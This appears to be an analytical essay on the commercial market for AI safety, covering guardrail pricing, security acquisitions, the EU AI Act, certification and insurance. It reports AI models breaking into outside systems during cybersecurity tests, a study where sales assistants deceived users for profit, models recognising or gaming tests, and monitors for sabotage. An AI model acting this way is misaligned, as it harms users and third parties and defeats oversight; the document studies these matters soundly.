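Effective parental controls could bring in new users if worried parents had been keeping their children away from AI. There may be few such families left, because 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds already use AI, according to a June survey by Common Sense Media (2026), the nonprofit that runs the institute. Parents might consider quiet hours and break reminders worth paying for, but these features reduce use when they work, which would lower demand for compute.

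### Why do people use something that worries them?

Public opinion seems to conflict with this growth. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Because the poll covered only Americans, Apptopia's US figures are a better comparison than ChatGPT's worldwide total, and they are more mixed. In May, chatbots' share of time spent in phone apps was about double what it was a year earlier, but it had fallen 8% since April, and the number of daily users had dropped for two months in a row.

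Some of the people who worry about AI may not use it. Apptopia estimates that 43% of US phone users have never used a chatbot app. That leaves 57% who have, while 64% of people think AI is developing too fast. If the two estimates describe similar populations, at least 21% of people are in both groups, so non-users can't account for all of the worry.

People may also worry about things that a safer chatbot wouldn't fix. TechSpot connects the decline in public opinion of AI with job losses and new data centres. In a March survey by Common Sense Media (2026), more than half of parents worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find work.

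Consumers also can't easily tell which product is safer, which makes safety harder to reward. A parent, for example, can't readily check whether an alert would arrive in an emergency. The Pentagon dispute was different because it was front-page news, so people could act on it without knowing anything about how the models worked.

Or people may care less than they tell pollsters. The women in the Chinese experiment on health chatbots would pay little or nothing to stop a chatbot collecting their questions. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 84% of parents worried about AI misusing children's data. Talking to children about AI safety is free, yet in the group's June survey, more than 4 in 10 children said that no parent or guardian had ever done so.

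The most persuasive explanation is that people who want AI to slow down keep using it for homework or work because quitting would be a real sacrifice and would barely affect the industry. Common Sense Media's March results fit this explanation well. More than two-thirds of the children surveyed used AI regularly, and three in four supported government oversight of it, though Common Sense Media didn't ask them to reconcile the two. If this explanation is right, public concern about AI is more likely to lead to new laws than to lost sales.

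## Who buys safety tools, certificates and insurance?

Companies buy some safety products and services separately from the model, which suggests that safety has commercial value. Most of what they buy protects them from attackers and data leaks, though, and the simplest tools cost very little. Laws and insurers create some further demand.

### What is for sale

In *AI safety needs startups*, an essay for the AI safety course provider BlueDot, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes sort safety products by customer. Developers of frontier models might buy tools for testing them or for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Companies that build applications on someone else's model might buy content filters or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Businesses and governments that use AI for important work might pay to log what it does and block mistakes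 as they happen. Mawby and Landes also include audits, certificates and insurance.

AI agents have created a market for security tools. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools for securing agents. The largest group, with 23 tools, detects and monitors the agents running inside a company. Another 17 filter text for attacks, leaks and unsafe output. The number of tools is weak evidence of spending, because the directory doesn't count customers and 42 of the tools are open source.

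Apollo Research, which became known for testing whether models deceive people, now sells one of these monitors, Watcher. Apollo introduced it in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which argues that people can't review every action once a company runs hundreds of agents. This is a version of the new-use claim, but Apollo doesn't report whether any customer has given agents more work because of the monitor.

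Apollo Research's monitor adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running a coding agent, according to *Announcing Watcher Live*. A company that spends $1 million a year on agents would pay $30,000 to $50,000 for the extra model use, plus Apollo's fee if it chooses the enterprise version over the free one. Apollo admits that security buyers find it hard to judge whether the monitor is worth the money, because the cost of a disaster that didn't happen is hard to estimate.

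### What a million checks cost

Cloud companies sell filters, usually called guardrails, that customers can add to their own AI applications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for Amazon's AI cloud service, prices a content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of text, each up to 1,000 characters long. Microsoft uses the same block size and gives customers 5,000 blocks a month free. Microsoft's *Content Safety* leaves the standard price blank, but Turbo360, which sells software for managing cloud costs, puts it at $0.38 per 1,000 blocks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists 2 million tokens a month free and $0.10 per million after that.

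OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation model, which scores text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm. Developers can attach it to requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI also gives away the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content under a policy the customer writes. Anyone can run it on their own chips or pay a host to run it. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller version at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

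For one million requests, each with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer, the AWS filter would cost $1,500. At about four characters per token, each exchange fills ten blocks, making 10 million blocks in total. The gpt-oss-safeguard model also has to process the customer's policy, perhaps another 500 tokens, and write out its reasoning. On OpenRouter it produces about one token for every seven it processes, which suggests roughly 400 tokens of output per check. For all one million requests, the input would cost $225 and the output $120.

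Answering the same million requests would cost $36,000 with Fable 5.2 at list price and $3,375 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the introductory rate listed in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Check | Cost per million requests | Compared with Fable 5.2's cost | Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Free | 0% | 0% |
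| Google's Model Armor | $250 | 0.7% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenRouter | $345 | 1% | 10% |
| One AWS content filter | $1,500 | 4% | 44% |
| Microsoft's Content Safety | $3,800 | 11% | 113% |

These services don't all check for the same things, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value. The table shows that a filter whose price is trivial next to a frontier model's can still be a large expense when used with a cheap model. Microsoft's check would cost more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at least until January 2027, when Google doubles the model's price.

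The cost also depends on how the provider charges. AWS charges separately for each kind of filter, so a customer who also wanted to block certain topics and hide personal information would pay $4,000 instead of $1,500. AWS also bills by the block, so a 50-character message costs as much to check as a 1,000-character one. Checking a million 50-character messages would cost $150 with one AWS filter and about $1 with Google's.

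### What a low price shows

Prices for content filters have fallen sharply. Microsoft announced its service at $0.75 per 1,000 blocks (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*), about twice the price Turbo360 now lists for it. Amazon cut the price of its filters by 80% in December 2024, from $0.75 to $0.15 (AWS, 2024, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*), and now also sells a text-only version for $0.07.

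Competition can push the filter's price down to what it costs to provide, so a low price doesn't mean that customers place a low value on it. At $1,500 per million requests, the AWS filter pays for itself if it prevents one $10,000 accident in every 6.7 million requests. A bank might be willing to pay ten times as much if it had no alternative.

Free tools are even harder to interpret. OpenAI may give away its moderation tool to make its paid models easier to sell, or because it wants developers to catch abuse before it becomes a scandal. If a developer chooses GPT-6.2 Astra because of the moderation tool, safety has helped sell tokens even though the tool earned no revenue.

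Low prices limit how much revenue these tools can bring in. On the OpenRouter marketplace, gpt-oss-safeguard processes 308 million input tokens a day, which comes to about $36 a day at list price, including output. Total use must be higher, because customers can also run the model themselves or buy it from other hosts. But even though the model is nearly free, it isn't heavily used on OpenRouter.

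### Who is buying the safety companies?

Cybersecurity companies have made most of the large acquisitions. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, all for products that defend AI systems against attacks. The sums grew in 2026, when CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). A month later, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, an agent security company, for $700 million (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*).

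In March 2026, OpenAI also announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a security business whose tools test AI systems for data leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The tools also look for agents that break company policy, which is closer to alignment than security testing is. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools, but some of those companies may never have paid for them, because part of the software is free.

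OpenAI plans to build the testing into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents at work. Other buyers are doing much the same. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) describes the software company Anaconda adding security and compliance to its platform. An analyst interviewed in Zorz's *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026) expects more of this. Once a tool becomes part of a platform, it no longer has a separate price.

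Investors have also funded new security companies. In September, Townsend (2026) reported a $50 million investment in a start-up that looks for malicious instructions and excessive permissions in the add-ons that agents use. Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems concerns privacy, since Opaque specialises in confidential computing (Kovacs, 2026).

Deals involving AI companies are still a small share of security mergers and acquisitions. Kovacs notes that SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

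The clearest example of investment in alignment is Goodfire, an interpretability company. It raised $50 million in 2025, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That is more than F5 agreed to pay for Zenity, so investors seem to think interpretability could be worth a lot.

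However, Goodfire also sells better models and scientific discoveries. It used interpretability to halve the rate at which one language model made things up, and to find a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. A hospital that wants those markers needs interpretability but doesn't need the model to be aligned with human values. Goodfire's valuation also reflects investors' expectations of future profits, and its announcement includes no revenue figures.

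The security industry has absorbed companies that people once thought of as AI safety businesses. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an essay from the research organisation Apart, includes Lakera and Fiddler among its examples of commercial safety work. One reader of BlueDot's essay recommends the security route to founders because companies already fear attacks and pay to prevent them.

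The same Apart essay contrasts $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the larger figure includes a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the author agreed. Much of this work happens inside ordinary AI projects, so sales by separate safety companies understate what businesses spend on safety in this broad sense.

### Can today's products help with more dangerous systems?

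Security and alignment sometimes overlap. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database is useful whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent made the mistake by itself. Hobbhahn bases an argument on this overlap in *The case for AGI safety products*. He runs Apollo Research and published the essay while Apollo was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation.

By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Hobbhahn means systems that could carry out AI safety research projects that would take an expert six months or more. An AGI safety product has to make such systems safer and also make a profit. His argument runs roughly as follows:

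1. The first such systems will probably be scaled-up versions of today's, so many of today's safety methods will still work on them.
2. Some methods apply to both ordinary and extreme failures. A well-calibrated monitor for data leaks, for instance, could be adapted to look for a model that is secretly working against its developer.
3. Ordinary failures are common, so a company that sells to many customers gets far more data and feedback than a research group would.
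4. Automated safety research will need a lot of money for compute, and investors can supply it faster than charities can.
5. Companies that care only about profit would probably start too late, because they wait for customers to experience a problem.

Hobbhahn thinks an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. That would be new demand for chips, but even $100 million is about 0.5% of what Anthropic would spend on research computing in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026.

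Hobbhahn thinks the argument depends mainly on whether safety work on current systems transfers to future ones. Someone who thinks safety depends on new theory should reject the argument. Hobbhahn agrees that theoretical research and most governance work should stay outside for-profit companies. He considers monitoring the most promising product but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

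The objection Hobbhahn takes most seriously is that customers will draw a company away from safety work. A start-up might build safety tests for AI developers, find that developers will pay more for capability tests, and gradually change its business. Or it might find too few developers to sell to and turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems have less to do with AGI. He worries that founders, himself included, will always find a reason to believe that the profitable choice is also the safe one.

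*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, an essay by a careers adviser, puts the objection more strongly. Nonprofits also have to please their funders, but funders usually want to improve the world, while customers want immediate improvements to their own lives. The adviser recommends trying a nonprofit first. Mawby and Landes reply that grant-funded researchers can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out, whereas a company that builds something useless soon runs out of customers.

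Another objection is that effective safety products could encourage the development of powerful AI. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay asks whether monitors would make AI reliable enough to use in more places, and so make powerful models more profitable to develop. Someone replying, apparently from Apollo, accepts that safety problems currently prevent some uses and that monitors could allow them, but expects little effect on the most advanced models. A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* argues that AI's mistakes significantly slow its development.

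These critics accept the new-use claim and consider it bad news. If they are right, a successful monitor would increase demand for AI. Whether the monitor made the world safer would depend on how much of its method carried over to dangerous systems.

### What European law requires

Some companies will buy safety tools because the law effectively requires it. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

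| Start date | Who it affects | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Everyone | No prohibited uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Developers of general AI models | Documentation and a copyright policy; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most powerful models |
| August 2026 | The same developers | The Commission can enforce these duties with fines |
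| December 2027, delayed from August 2026 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| August 2028, delayed from August 2027 | AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Much the same |

The rules for high-risk uses are the most likely to lead ordinary businesses to buy safety tools. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan will have to keep logs for at least six months and have someone competent oversee the system. It could buy software for the logs, but much of the cost will be for staff, lawyers and paperwork, which use little compute. Companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves, which limits the work for outside auditors.

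The rules for the most powerful models create some demand for specialist testers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply, and those who sign its safety chapter generally agree to bring in independent evaluators. Only a few companies make models this large, so the market is small, though it is the closest to Hobbhahn's idea of an AGI safety product.

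Required spending doesn't necessarily raise demand for AI. The bank may use AI for fewer loans if compliance is expensive, or for more if clear rules reassure its lawyers. In Tsoy's model, strict rules could slow adoption.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, a company pays an auditor to check that it has identified the risks of its AI systems, made people responsible for them and kept reviewing how well its controls work. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold certificates for at least some of their products.

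The auditor examines the organisation's procedures rather than certifying that a model is safe. Two companies that each had a sound process for dealing with their own risks could both pass, even if one sold a much more dangerous model. The standard is voluntary, and a certificate doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies have been writing separate standards for that law.

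Suppliers mostly buy certificates to answer questions from their own customers. A hospital's purchasing team can ask for one document instead of interviewing every supplier about its controls. That saves both sides time and may speed up a sale, a commercial benefit even if the model is unchanged. Security certificates work the same way. Goodfire, for example, announced in May 2026 that it had obtained SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on how a company protects data.

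### What insurers ask for

Insurers can create demand for safety by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. So far, some have mainly tried to avoid AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording for excluding claims arising from generative AI.

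AI risk is hard to insure partly because there are few past claims from which to estimate it, and partly because thousands of companies may use the same model. A fire at one office doesn't usually cause fires at others, but a flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from all its users at once. An insurer that could cover one large loss might still be unable to pay ten thousand smaller ones together.

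Other insurers attach conditions to their cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies from insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system to determine its expected performance. The AI Underwriting Company, one of Hobbhahn's examples of an AGI safety company, combines insurance with its own safety standard for AI agents.

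An insurer's terms can give a safety tool a measurable value. If an insurer sells $1 million of cover and expects a 2% chance each year of paying it all, it needs at least $20,000 a year in premiums. If a monitor convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the premium could fall by $10,000. A monitor that costs less than that a year would then pay for itself, even without counting any uninsured losses it prevents.

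Insurers have done something similar in cybersecurity. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many refused to cover companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. This probably persuaded some reluctant companies to add that protection. Insurers had data from many past claims showing that it worked, but they don't have a comparable record for AI monitors yet.

### Would buyers keep paying without the rules?

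A company will keep a safety tool that is worth more to it than it costs, even if no law requires it. Suppose a monitor costs a bank $100,000 a year, prevents $60,000 of expected losses and saves $70,000 in expected fines. The bank will buy the monitor while the law imposes those fines and cancel it if the law is repealed. If the monitor costs $40,000, the bank will keep it either way. Companies would therefore probably keep cheap filters after a law was repealed, but they might drop expensive audits.

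Security tools have the best prospects. Companies were already buying them before the high-risk rules applied, so those rules can't be the main reason for the purchases, although some buyers may be preparing early or complying with older privacy and banking laws. Companies would keep getting certificates as long as their customers asked for them. Demand for conditional insurance depends on companies' fear of lawsuits, which would remain even if an AI law were repealed.

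Tools that protect only outsiders are the most vulnerable, because without a penalty they save the customer nothing.

Researchers could use the delay to the AI Act to test this. They could compare European companies that use AI for hiring or lending with similar companies whose uses aren't high-risk, and see whether spending on logs and monitoring fell in the first group after the Commission proposed the delay. A fall would suggest that the companies had been buying mainly because of the deadline. If spending didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because the companies would still have to comply by December 2027.

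## Does the safety that customers pay for reduce the gravest risks?

Catastrophic risks are the extreme case of harm to outsiders. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, or escaped its developer's control, most of the victims would never have bought anything from that developer. Customers would benefit from preventing such a disaster only as much as everyone else, whether or not they had paid for safety.

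A safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $100 million a year to the world. A company that would bear a hundred-thousandth of the loss should value the safeguard at about $1,000 a year, and only if its own purchase decides whether the developer keeps it. If the decision depends on 1,000 such customers, each should value its purchase at about $1 a year.

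The size of a potential disaster doesn't give a customer much more reason to pay for safety, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. A disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over costs its shareholders the same as one that would bankrupt it once. The same is true of the AI developer.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, so AI companies have a shared commercial interest in avoiding disasters. But a developer that delays a release for three more months of testing bears the lost sales alone, while its rivals enjoy much of the benefit. It also can't be sure how much the extra testing will help. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. In 2025, twelve companies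 published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

### Failures a buyer would notice

One reply, from Hobbhahn, is that the same methods can prevent both ordinary and extreme failures, so what customers spend on safety can reduce the gravest risks even if they don't care about catastrophe. This argument holds much better for some methods than for others.

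Monitoring is a fairly good example of a product that could also reduce the gravest risks, because similar software can catch an agent that deletes a bank's database and one that secretly works against its developer. The bank will notice the deletion within hours and pay to prevent another, but it can't detect sabotage inside the developer's offices, where the danger may be greater. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own. A better monitor for customers reduces that danger only if the developer also uses it internally.

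Training against harmful shortcuts also serves both purposes. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Any business that uses agents would want both model faults fixed, because they could lead an agent to convince itself that broken code works or to damage a server to finish a job.

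Customers could hardly have discovered the incidents, though. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The victims were third parties, and no customer's work had gone wrong.

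Classifiers that block help with weapons are the hardest case for the reply. Customers notice when a classifier blocks a harmless question but have no reason to notice when it lets a dangerous one through. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and lowered its assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, Microsoft reportedly reacted to Fable 5's data-retention rule within a day.

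| Method | Failure a buyer would notice | Failure a buyer could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | Deleted files or leaked records | Sabotage of the developer's own research |
| Training against harmful shortcuts | Faked results or damaged systems | A model that behaves well only when it detects a test |
| Classifiers against weapons | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions answered |

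Customers also judge the model they have now, while the gravest risks mostly concern later ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, customer satisfaction today is weak evidence that a developer's methods will keep working.

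### When the buyer profits from harming the user

The buyer may not mind even if the model harms its own users. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when a company tells an AI sales assistant to make money but a user needs honest advice. Both work at Prolific, which recruits participants for research studies.

The study used 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the assistant had a list of products and could see the profit on each one, and the most profitable products were the most dangerous to the user. Each scenario came with five versions of the company's instructions. The neutral version had no sales goal, and the most extreme told the model that only revenue mattered and to leave out any caveat that might put a customer off.

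Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in conversations with eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the user) to 10 (the assistant fully carried out harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a "catastrophic failure", meaning that the assistant had actively harmed or deceived the user. This is far milder than the catastrophes in the rest of this discussion.

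| Model | Catastrophic failures, all areas | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Petrova and Burden present these as rates under the most extreme instructions. That seems doubtful, because each model had only 32 scenarios at that level, so a single failure would make the rate 3%, and GPT-5.2's rate is 2%. The rates probably cover milder instructions too.

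The average score was 1.08 with neutral instructions and about six times as high with the most extreme ones. Grok told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged the user from asking a doctor. Gemini described a cleaning product as potentially lethal in its written reasoning but recommended it anyway. Even under neutral instructions to put safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan an elaborate deception to hide a trip to Syria from her parents.

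The title refers to the finding that models did not become more careful as the possible harm grew. Five of the eight models scored significantly worse in the more dangerous scenarios. The scoring could explain some of this, since a judge may treat the same behaviour more harshly when a life is at stake. But a model with a firm limit should score close to 1 in the gravest scenarios, and many of these models scored 5 or more.

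Using Claude to judge Claude is a weakness, but the researchers checked for favouritism and found almost none, and human raters mostly agreed with the judge (a correlation of 0.84). The study used simulated users and only English conversations, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

The buyer here is the company that writes the instructions, so an assistant that obeys them is in one sense doing what its paying customer wants. A real retailer probably wouldn't want to sell the lethal cleaning product, because it would be sued. Its interests differ more from the user's when the harm is slow or hard to trace, as with an unsuitable investment or a useless supplement. In those cases, a ruthless retailer might prefer Grok's behaviour to Claude's.

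Claude's result shows that a developer can protect users from its own customers and still sell a great deal to businesses, but not that the protection helped sales. People outside the transaction are in a weaker position than these users, who can at least complain or shop elsewhere.

### What safety scores measure

A buyer who wanted to pay for lower catastrophic risk would need a way to measure it. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that many safety tests of the time did this poorly. Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely results on each safety test tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a developer could improve its "safety" results simply by training a bigger model. On one measure, though, more capable models were more dangerous, because they knew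 more about subjects useful for making weapons.

Petrova and Burden's test avoids this problem. Llama 3.3 70B, probably the least capable of the eight models, failed less than half as often as Grok 4.1, so the test must measure something other than general ability.

A newer difficulty is that developers may train models on material that resembles the tests. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Without one, a developer can't easily prove to customers that it has reduced that risk, even if it has. A customer who paid extra for the safest model might instead get one that is more capable or better at passing tests.

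### Lower risk per use and higher total risk

Safety that customers pay for could also increase the gravest risks if developers spend the extra revenue on more powerful and dangerous models, as some readers of Hobbhahn's essay feared.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's customers give its agents 1 billion tasks a year, and one in a million ends in a serious accident. Better safeguards then cut the accident rate by 60%, and customers respond by doubling their use. The developer spends the extra revenue on research, which raises its research compute by 50%. The yearly chance that its research leads to a catastrophe rises in proportion, from 0.10% to 0.15%. A catastrophe does as much harm as 10 million accidents.

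| | Before the safeguards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Accidents a year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Expected yearly harm, counted in accidents | 11,000 | 15,800 |
| Expected harm per million tasks | 11 | 7.9 |

Customers see fewer accidents, and the expected harm per task falls by 28%. But total expected harm rises by 44%, because nearly all of it comes from the research. To return the total to its original level, the safety work would also have to make each unit of research compute about a third less dangerous. Whether total expected harm rises or falls in this example therefore depends on how well methods developed for customers work on the developer's most powerful models.

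Total risk also depends on where the growth comes from. If the customers come from a rival that would have spent their money on research at least as dangerous, total risk may stay the same or even fall. This is close to Amodei's view. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research among his reasons for doubting the company. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei calls these ordinary business and writes that the race to the top works far better when the company running it is at the frontier.

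*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) accepts that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. But it argues that when Anthropic most needs a lead to use for alignment research, that lead is likely to be less than a month. If so, years of faster growth would have gained very little extra time for safety.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

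Anthropic's safety policy shows what can happen when safety threatens to cost a great deal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recounts that in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic restructured the policy to separate the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". According to Calvin, Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

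Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the strictest levels would require, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

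Anthropic also wrote that it had been able to introduce its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs". It kept those protections but gave up the promise that could have stopped it from training or selling models. This fits the externality objection well, because a company can absorb a modest cost for other people's benefit but would struggle to absorb the cost of a long pause. Pausing would have been much cheaper if its customers had been willing to wait for a safer model. In the announcement, Anthropic looks to governments and other developers for help with the expensive safeguards and doesn't mention customers.

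The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Revisions have since become more frequent. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the first 29 months and five between February and July 2026. Frequent revision lets Anthropic correct mistakes quickly, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule that may change next month.

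Anthropic has made real sacrifices in other cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months is longer than the gap between Mythos's announcement and the release of Fable 5, so Amodei is presumably counting from when Mythos was ready. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after the recent incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations compelled them in several cases.

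Customers don't seem to have asked for any of these sacrifices, which depended on the judgement of the company's leaders or on outside pressure. Profitable models made the sacrifices easier to afford.

### Low risk because the models can't do enough

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. In a review for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But they attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods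 would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's power to veto the review's publication would normally be a reason to distrust a favourable verdict, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. A company using its veto to protect sales would also be unlikely to have allowed those criticisms.

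If limited capability is the main thing keeping the gravest risks low, the market may not take care of those risks. Customers pay for capability above all, and they move quickly to new models. Each improvement they buy would remove some of the protection, and safeguards and alignment training would have to improve fast enough to replace it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the margin may already be shrinking. The review followed in November, drew on much more confidential data, and covered the danger that models will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
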